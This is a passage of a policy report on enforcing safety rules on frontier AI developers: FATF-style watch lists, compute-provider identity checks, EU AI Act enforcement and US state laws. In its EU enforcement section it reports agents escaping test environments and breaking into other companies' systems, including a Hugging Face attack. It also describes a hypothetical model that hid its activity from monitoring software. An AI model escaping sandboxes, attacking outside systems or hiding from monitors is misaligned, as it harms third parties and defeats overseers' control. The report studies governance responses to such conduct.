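| Trigger | State's rules or oversight fall short | Unacceptable risk in a model above the threshold | State lacks certified rules | |
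| Listed party | State | Developer | State | |
| Consultation | | | | |
| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products, possibly also chips | Pause in development | No imports of advanced chips | |
| Route back | Certification | | Certification | |

Consultation is probably the easiest gap to fill, because FATF already has a procedure for it. As National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains, countries on the grey list have serious deficiencies but have promised to fix them within agreed periods. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the list in October 2026 after completing their action plans and receiving successful on-site visits. Countries with worse deficiencies go on a blacklist and face extra checks and sometimes countermeasures. An IAIO with a grey list could warn a state and negotiate with it before anyone banned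 its goods.

### Grey lists for AI

Several writers have recommended FATF as a model for AI. One of them, Shlomit Wagman, used to chair its risk group and offered her experience there as a basis for AI governance in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026). But no published proposal seems to put AI developers themselves on a watch list or grey list by name.

Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommends FATF as a model for the Hiroshima process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for advanced AI, but says that FATF's country lists do not transfer easily to AI safety. There are at least two reasons to agree. Nearly every country has banks, but very few have a frontier developer, so a grey list of host states would either include the United States or China or be almost empty. A grey list also depends on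 gatekeepers acting on it. A listing does not by itself oblige American banks to make extra checks on every customer connected to the country, but banks do have a legal duty to assess their customers' risks. Most companies that supply AI developers have no similar duty.

### Customer checks by compute providers

Some researchers want to require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. As Ansari describes it, a cloud company would verify the identity of anyone renting computing power on a large scale, along with the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

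These checks would make a list enforceable. A cloud company could report large jobs by a developer on the watch list and refuse jobs from a designated developer. The check on owners would also expose a listed developer that returned under a new company name.

Ansari cites a version by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. The provider does not need access to the customer's data or code. If the threshold is 10^25 operations and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, each chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 operations, and a developer reaches the threshold after about 6.9 million chip-hours. A provider that warns at half the threshold would do so at about 3.5 million chip-hours.

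However, Larkfield can divide the job among three providers, each of which would see about 2.3 million chip-hours and raise no warning. Ansari calls this kind of splitting the main difficulty and notes that customers can also split work between countries. To detect it, providers would have to pool their totals, preferably across borders. Software that recognizes AI training from signs such as power use might also help to find hidden jobs. It has reached 95% accuracy on cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. None of these measures covers a developer that trains in its own data centre, unless the regulator can apply the same reporting duties there.

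*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international rules on compute providers. Such rules help because a customer can switch providers much more easily than a company can move its engineers. If one country requires identity checks and its neighbour does not, customers who want to avoid the checks will rent compute from the neighbour.

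### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some American policy writers would reward developers that opt in to safety standards, rather than penalize those that don't. The government would authorize private bodies to set the standards and certify developers that meet them. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Developers could decline certification, but they would remain exposed to these lawsuits.

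Certification is more attractive to a developer that expects to lose more in court. If Larkfield sees a 10% chance each year of a $50 million judgment that certification would prevent, the protection is worth $5 million a year, and Larkfield would accept any standard that costs less. The regulator can also credibly threaten to withdraw the protection, because doing so would not deprive any hospital of its software. In Harrington's model, certification would be the status that a firm complies to keep.

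Protecting privately certified developers from liability has serious drawbacks for the largest risks. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a company with $10 billion gains far less than $100 billion from protection against a $100 billion claim. Victims lose their claim against a certified developer even if the certifier made a mistake. Competing certifiers may also attract customers by being lenient, unless the government withdraws the authority of those that do.

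Legal protection is an even weaker reward for foreign developers. A country can offer it only in its own courts, and a developer with few assets there has little to fear from those courts anyway. So a foreign developer is likely to opt in for the protection only when the country could also have collected a fine from it. To attract developers its courts can't reach, the country would have to offer something else, such as market access.

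### Why a leading state would join

Penalties and rewards for developers do not explain why the United States or China would accept outside limits on its own companies. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Martin and Kelly sound more optimistic, since they claim that mutual restraint is already the rational choice.

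Suppose two countries each get 2 if both race and 4 if both hold back, while a country that holds back alone gets 0. If racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 3, both countries do best when both hold back. But if a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so it should hold back only if q is more than two-thirds. If racing ahead is instead worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3q on average, which is always more than 4q, so a country does better by racing however likely its rival is to hold back.

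A penalty can change this. If a country that races expects to lose 1.5 through detection and punishment, it should hold back whenever its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. Wagman essentially proposes this. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants detection and penalties to make complying a better strategy than cheating. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed danger arriving faster than safeguards, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

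Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. History gives some reason for pessimism about both approaches. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This objection is weaker against rules for civilian AI, but it still applies if the same models are useful to armies.

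State certification gives a leading state continued access to foreign customers and lets its own regulator deal with its laboratories. The state gains a fair amount from this if most large markets belong to the scheme, but little if only a few small countries do. The conditional treaty requires a larger concession, because a foreign institute would have a say in whether an American or Chinese developer may continue. Its main attraction is that the rival's developers face the same pause, so neither country has much reason to join first. The chip agreement is most attractive to states that need imported chips. China might sign to get better ones, but the United States would have to sell them to its main competitor in return for promises that are hard to check.

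### Who lists a powerful member

Even if the leading states join, somebody has to be willing to find them at fault. Trager and colleagues suggest a board that includes states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. A broad board would be harder for one government to capture. But it would also have to vote to cut off a state whose AI the other members use every day, so its threat to do so has the same credibility problem as country C's ban on the models in its hospitals.

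Giving more votes to states with more AI companies makes a fair finding even less likely. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes an organization in which peer review would put pressure on national regulators. States would hold twice as many votes in total as non-state members, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts. If one country hosted half of these companies, it would have half of the state votes, or a third of all votes. If the companies shared the non-state votes equally, those in that country would hold another sixth. The country and its companies would together have half the votes, enough to block any listing that needs a majority.

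*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an American agency to review the security of frontier models, with proportionate remedies and a path toward allies recognizing each other's reviews. Mutual recognition would spare developers duplicate reviews, but every state with a leading developer would be judging its own companies.

Governments have so far agreed to talk but have given nobody the power to list anyone. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This resembles a consultation step, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither measure includes enforcement or verification. The same month, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification,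 according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The American and Chinese leaders were not among them.

Companies have sometimes signed international agreements that their own governments have not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic joined six countries in signing the Paris declaration of November 2026 and committed to some independent testing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

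Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a plan that doesn't require the participation of the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes it: countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. They could then list a developer without listing its government. If the countries were prepared to go without a developer's models, that developer would lose far more customers by refusing their conditions than by refusing those of a single country.

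## Laws in force in the European Union and US states

The EU already does much of what LaForge and Orr want middle powers to do. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to meet safety duties to access the European market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act has versions of consultation, designation and conditional penalties, but no watch list of developers suspected of breaking the rules.

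### Notification and the list of powerful models

Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, like Larkfield's, may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal guide, explains that the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer did not report.

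Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A bank that consulted the list would learn only that a model is powerful, because models are listed regardless of whether their developers report incidents.

A developer can't get its model off the list through good behaviour either. It can ask for a review six months after the Commission designates the model, and again six months after each refusal, but it must give new and detailed reasons why the model no longer poses systemic risk. A model rarely becomes less capable, so the best argument would probably be that few people still use it. The EU's list therefore gives developers none of the incentive that delisting provides in Harrington's model.

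Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU before they put a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and cooperates with the Commission. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the Commission why. The Commission therefore has a contact and a set of documents in the EU. However, the representative need not hold any of the developer's money, so appointing one does not ensure that the Commission can collect a fine from a developer abroad.

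### From questions to a ban

A developer's staff can report a breach to the Commission through an anonymous whistleblower tool, and a company that has built a product on the developer's model can also complain. Ordinary users have fewer options. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers. A hospital using Larkfield's model could not use that tool to complain about a missing incident report, but the software company that built the hospital's system could complain through a separate channel.

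The first formal step is usually an information request under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the developer's answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer has answered every question. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including access that the developer does not give its own staff. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logging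 that would record what the testers do. Outside experts may run the tests, and the Commission has to consider whether they had a contract with any model developer in at least the previous 12 months.

These powers partly solve the problem Larkfield's regulator had with the logs in country B. The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in California without permission, but it can fine a developer that refuses to give them access to its model.

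Under Article 93, the Commission can issue its strongest orders. It can tell a developer to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Act calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

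The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access to a model, or a corrective measure. The dialogue probably matters most before a corrective measure, because the developer can then offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and take no further action. The implementing act lets the Commission reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitments, if misleading information led the Commission to close it, or if the model's risks change considerably.

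In an emergency, the Commission can impose interim measures before opening formal proceedings if it has prima facie evidence of a breach. For instance, it can keep a model off the market when there is an imminent threat of serious harm to health.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Act's ceiling of 7% or €35 million is for prohibited practices, such as the AI "nudification" apps described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

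Suppose Larkfield has a turnover of €1 billion, which makes its maximum fine €30 million. If repairing its monitoring costs €5 million, the repair is worthwhile under Becker's rule once the chance of the maximum fine reaches one in six. Still, the European fine is weak in one respect because, unlike country C's, it doesn't grow each day the developer waits. The Commission would have to order the repair and then fine Larkfield for ignoring the order.

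### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it describes these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, turns them into specific commitments. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign.

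Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days, and sometimes a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. After a serious incident, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, then a final report within 60 days. The reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it.

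A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still meet every duty in the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what the developer is doing.

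This is a little like Harrington's two groups of firms, one of which inspectors watch more closely, but developers choose their group, and the maximum fine is the same in both. However, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which could help a signatory that honestly tried to keep them.

Signing the Code also settles some arguments about what the law requires. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But CSIS points out that the text of the Act doesn't require it. The discrepancy makes little difference to OpenAI, which accepted outside testing when it signed the Code. Meta could argue that its own tests are an adequate alternative, and the Commission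 would have to decide whether they are.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission used its new powers within a month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Virkkunen later told reporters that about ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and some 20 companies about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, perhaps because it mistook the overall total for that group's count.

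The Commission sent the copyright requests to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. It had therefore tried persuasion first and then compelled answers from those that stayed away, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The safety requests were also partly consultative, since they included guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

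Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

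Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem for any regime that relies on self-reporting, because heavier penalties for concealment won't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

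No evaluation, formal proceedings or fine against a model developer under the Act had become public by early December 2026. Reporters covering enforcement haven't mentioned any designation under Article 52 or a published list of systemic-risk models either. That is weaker evidence, because they were mostly following the hacking incidents and could have missed a designation that the Commission didn't advertise.

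Four months is a short time in which to judge the Act. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that investigations may follow. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission seems to be preparing for evaluations. It added 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

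Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-backup company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. He may be right, but the Commission has never withdrawn a leading model from the market, and doing so would also take the model away from European customers. Developers have good reason to wonder whether the Commission would go that far, especially when the American government objects to European penalties on American companies.

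### Models that stay inside the company

The Act may not cover the models involved in the questions about escaped agents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, in OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, uses the term "internal deployment" for a model that only its developer can use. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

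Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and tests before release are generally outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents during testing. Several provisions support this reading. The duties apply to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 also exempts testing and development before release, as well as models made solely for scientific research.

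Andrš disagrees and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, examines four ways to read Article 2 as covering internal deployment, along with the objections to them. For instance, Article 2 applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes the company's own use. Article 2 also applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output.

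Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, may best support the wider reading. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties when the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and when people's rights are not affected. A developer whose internal model writes much of the code for its next commercial model would have trouble arguing that the internal model is not essential to providing that product.

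Huijts's reading is the better fit for an ordinary test of an unfinished model, but it is much less convincing when hundreds of employees use an unreleased model for their daily work, because a company could then avoid the safety duties by delaying release indefinitely. Virkkunen's remark that companies must report incidents like these suggests that the Commission prefers the wider reading, but the EU's courts will make the final decision.

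Larkfield's case would depend on the answer, because its model hid activity from the monitoring software during ordinary internal work. On Huijts's reading, the EU could do little unless Larkfield also sold the model. Californian law is clearer than European law about internal use. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

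### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. According to CSIS, all three require developers to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe and to publish a framework explaining how they do so. None includes the shutdown requirement from the vetoed SB 1047. A blank cell in this table means that a detail is unconfirmed, not that the law omits it.

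| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Trained a model with over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Close to California's | |
| Safety framework | Public and binding on the developer | Public, with more detail than California requires | Public |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | |
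| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | Mandatory |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | |

Governor Hochul's office said when she signed the act that New York's penalties rise for repeat offenders. That makes New York's law slightly more like a tiered regime than California's, but a $3 million penalty is only 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. CSIS also notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections, so an engineer like Larkfield's would be taking a greater risk there.

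In California, a developer sets many of its own rules. Kodama and Chen explain that it risks a civil penalty if it breaks the safety framework it published. This makes companies take their promises seriously, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. If Larkfield's framework says the company "may consider" an outside review of its monitoring, the state will struggle to show that Larkfield broke the framework by skipping the review.

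ARI's advocacy brief *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, is more positive about California's first year. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues point out that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become real, and models have broken into outside databases.

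Even so, they say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. This concedes much of ARI's point, since the state cannot verify much without evaluators and good reports. Some of the contributors have a stake in the subject. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic.

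Illinois has gone furthest towards solving the verification problem, by making outside evaluation mandatory. Legislators in California and New York included this requirement in earlier versions of their bills but later removed it. A developer that hires an evaluator to comply with Illinois law will have results for the same model it sells in California, so the rule could improve safety well beyond Illinois. For that to happen, the evaluator would have to be independent enough to report unfavorable results about a paying client.

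The state laws may not last long enough to build a record. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress to override the ones it considers cumbersome. A developer that expects a court to strike down a law, or Congress to override it, has less reason to fear its penalties.

### Binding duties elsewhere

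Few other governments have such laws in force. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared rules in 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They left out the United States and China to focus on places with no frontier developer of their own, which have to govern models built elsewhere. They looked for rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents.

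Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions in the survey had provisions in at least three of the areas surveyed, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings. It can tell its government that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the developer do anything about it.

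Where binding duties exist, they mostly fall on companies that use AI, because regulators already supervise those companies for other reasons. Prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. Schwab and colleagues therefore conclude that enforcement can begin only after harm occurs.

The incident reporting rules have gaps even in the EU and California. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison in which Gomez and others found no duty to report near misses and no way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report. If an AI agent broke into ten companies and did minor damage at each, a regulator might receive no report at all.

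The survey is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and a count of provisions weights minor and major rules equally. The findings could also change fairly soon, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 countries.

Developers might apply the EU's rules everywhere, which would protect people in these countries without any new laws. Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about how likely this is. Christoph argues that a developer can sell one model worldwide and produce the European paperwork only for Europe, because paperwork is cheap compared with training. Iradukunda replies that the Code of Practice requires changes to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much.

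Each of them is probably right about some of the duties. If Larkfield fixes its model to satisfy the Commission, users in Kenya get the safer model too. But Larkfield's incident reports go to Brussels, and Kenyan regulators will see them only if Kenya passes its own reporting law or the EU agrees to share them.

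## Statistical studies of lists of countries

AI laws are too new to show whether public listing changes behavior, so the statistical evidence has to come from older lists of countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards on money laundering, has listed countries with weak controls since 2000. In 1989 the United States began listing countries that fail to protect intellectual property, under its Special 301 process. Since 2012 the EU has issued yellow and red cards to countries that tolerate illegal fishing.

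| Stage | FATF | Special 301 | EU fishing cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Grey list | Watch List, Priority Watch List | Yellow card |
| Consultation | A year to fix faults before listing, then an action plan | Talks, with an action plan after a year on the Priority Watch List | Formal dialogue and action plan |
| Designation | Black list | Priority Foreign Country | Red card |
| Conditional penalty | Extra bank checks, then countermeasures | Possible tariffs or loss of trade benefits | Ban on importing the country's catch |
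| Delisting | After an on-site visit | When US trade officials are satisfied | When the EU accepts the reforms |

### From evaluation to black list

FATF and its regional partners evaluate countries by peer review and award two sets of grades. Technical compliance measures whether a country has adopted the rules in FATF's 40 recommendations. Effectiveness measures whether the country's system achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting money launderers.

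Countries with poor grades go to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. Under FATF's procedures for the current round of evaluations, as they stood in October 2024, any one of these results triggers a referral:

- The country fails at least 15 of the 40 recommendations, with "partially compliant" counting as a failure.
- It fails at least three of six key recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
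- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes.

FATF's general web page, *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, still puts the first threshold at 20 failed recommendations. Both numbers are probably right, because the older rules continue to apply to countries from the previous round (FATF 2022). FATF amended the newer procedures again in June 2026.

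Many referred countries never reach the grey list. FATF actively reviews its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in their financial systems, and leaves most of the others in a pool. FATF (2024) expected these new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists. According to its announcement, FATF will actively review one of the world's least developed countries only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Under its procedures, countries above $10 billion are actively reviewed unless the group agrees that they don't pose such a risk. Because FATF decides by consensus, a few doubtful members can keep a least developed country out of active review, or keep a country above $10 billion in it.

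A country under active review normally has 12 months to fix its main faults, and if it succeeds, FATF ends the review without listing the country. Otherwise the country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and goes on the grey list. About a year later, FATF can decide that the country has made too little progress and ask for extra checks on its transactions. If that fails, FATF can call for countermeasures. To get off the grey list, a country must complete its plan and then host a team of at least five reviewers, who normally stay for two days. The reviewers can confirm that an agency has staff and a budget, but in two days they can hardly tell whether it will still be doing its job in a year.

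Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024, had substantially completed its plan by June 2026 and left that October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023. In its June statement, FATF (2026) noted that all of their deadlines had expired and encouraged both countries to keep going. Larkfield's fine started automatically when it missed its deadline, whereas FATF chooses whether to escalate. It has threatened to do so with Vietnam, which must show tangible improvement by the next plenary meeting, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

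After October's removals, 18 countries remained on the grey list and three on the black list. SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, says that by October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries, publicly listed 112 and removed 85 of those after reforms. But FATF itself decides which countries have reformed, and the figures don't show how many of the 85 would have changed their laws without being listed.

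### How much a listing costs

Grey-listing doesn't oblige banks to make extra checks, so any cost depends on what banks and investors choose to do. FinIntegrity, a website on financial crime, says that financial institutions use FATF's evaluations in their own risk ratings and may refuse clients from badly graded countries. Local companies then have a reason to lobby their government for reform.

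*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) finds evidence that putting states on a watch list led international banks to move resources away from them and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse calls this market enforcement. If the finding is right, a watch list with no legal penalty can still change national law.

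Two IMF economists found a very large effect on investment. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. So many things influence capital flows that researchers can easily choose control variables that favour a particular result, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose the controls from a long list. They estimate that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment falls by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9% and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. (They estimated each effect separately, so the parts do not add up to the total.)

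In an economy of $50 billion, 7.6% of GDP is $3.8 billion, a large penalty for a list with no legal force. An effect this large is unlikely to be typical, since 3.0% of GDP is about as much foreign direct investment as many developing countries receive in total. Small offshore financial centres may be raising the average, because their capital flows are huge compared with their GDP.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) questions whether markets punish listed countries. The fuller version of the analysis uses a more complete record of listings and four measures of money flows: cross-border banking liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank assistance. The usual method compares each country with itself before and after listing, then subtracts changes that affected every country in the same year. This method can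 mislead when countries join the list at different times, because countries already on the list become part of the comparison group. With newer methods that deal with this problem, listing had no statistically significant relationship with any of the four flows.

This null result is hard to reconcile with a 3.0% loss in foreign direct investment, though it doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Case-Ruchala and Nance offer a plausible explanation: banks have better information. FATF's lists compete with dozens or even hundreds of others, and specialist companies sell banks risk profiles of individual clients. A bank that can look up a Kenyan exporter's owners and payment history learns little more from seeing Kenya on a list.

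Governments change their laws to avoid being listed, even though markets rarely react to a listing. A list may therefore work because governments fear a market reaction. This could help a regulator that has no power to impose fines, but the effect may weaken if governments learn how rare the reaction is.

A panel of 177 countries from 2000 to 2020 shows more mixed results. Development aid and World Bank loans fell while countries were on the grey list, and stayed lower after they left. Between 2010 and 2015, when FATF was most active, listing was also associated with falling stock market values. But bad loans and risk premiums improved, as FATF would hope. The researchers warn that these are correlations, and that listing and the financial changes may have common causes. Their finding on World Bank lending also conflicts with Case-Ruchala and Nance's, so the effect of listing is disputed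 even for the least market-driven of these flows.

### Selection into the list

FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions deter investors whether or not a country is listed. Suppose that 20 countries have poor controls on money laundering and that ten of them are also in a banking crisis, which reduces capital inflows by 6% of GDP. FATF lists eight of the crisis countries and two of the others. Even if listing has no effect, inflows fall by an average of 4.8% of GDP in the listed countries and 1.2% in the unlisted ones. Someone who carelessly compared the two averages would conclude that listing reduces inflows by 3.6% of GDP.

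Researchers can measure a banking crisis and control for it, but they have more trouble with something like a government's loss of interest in fighting corruption, which investors may notice long before it appears in any dataset.

Other biases make listing look weaker than it is. FATF publishes a country's evaluation at least a year before it can list the country based on that evaluation, so banks may have reacted before the listing. Some countries reform during the observation year and are never listed. They are like the developers in the earlier example that complied before the deadline. A study of listed countries leaves out these successes.

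Comparing countries just above and below one of FATF's thresholds would avoid some of these problems and come closer to an experiment. A country that fails 15 recommendations is probably much like one that fails 14, but only the first is certain to be referred on that criterion. A country with a financial system of $11 billion is actively reviewed, while one with a system of $9 billion may not be. The estimate would be imprecise, however, because so few countries are near any one threshold.

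Estimates based mostly on poorer countries may be of little use for a rich one that investors know well and can't easily avoid. In February 2025, the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) noted that low-income countries were over-represented on the grey list and that more than half of the countries on it were in Sub-Saharan Africa, though Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco had recently joined.

### Passing laws and enforcing them

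Morse's finding about new laws is stronger evidence of formal compliance than of real compliance. A parliament can make terrorist financing a crime without the police ever investigating a case. FATF's own grades show a wide gap between the two, with technical compliance at 76% and effectiveness at only 21%, according to figures reported by CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that in the least developed countries, FATF rated 84% of the outcomes it assessed as having low effectiveness.

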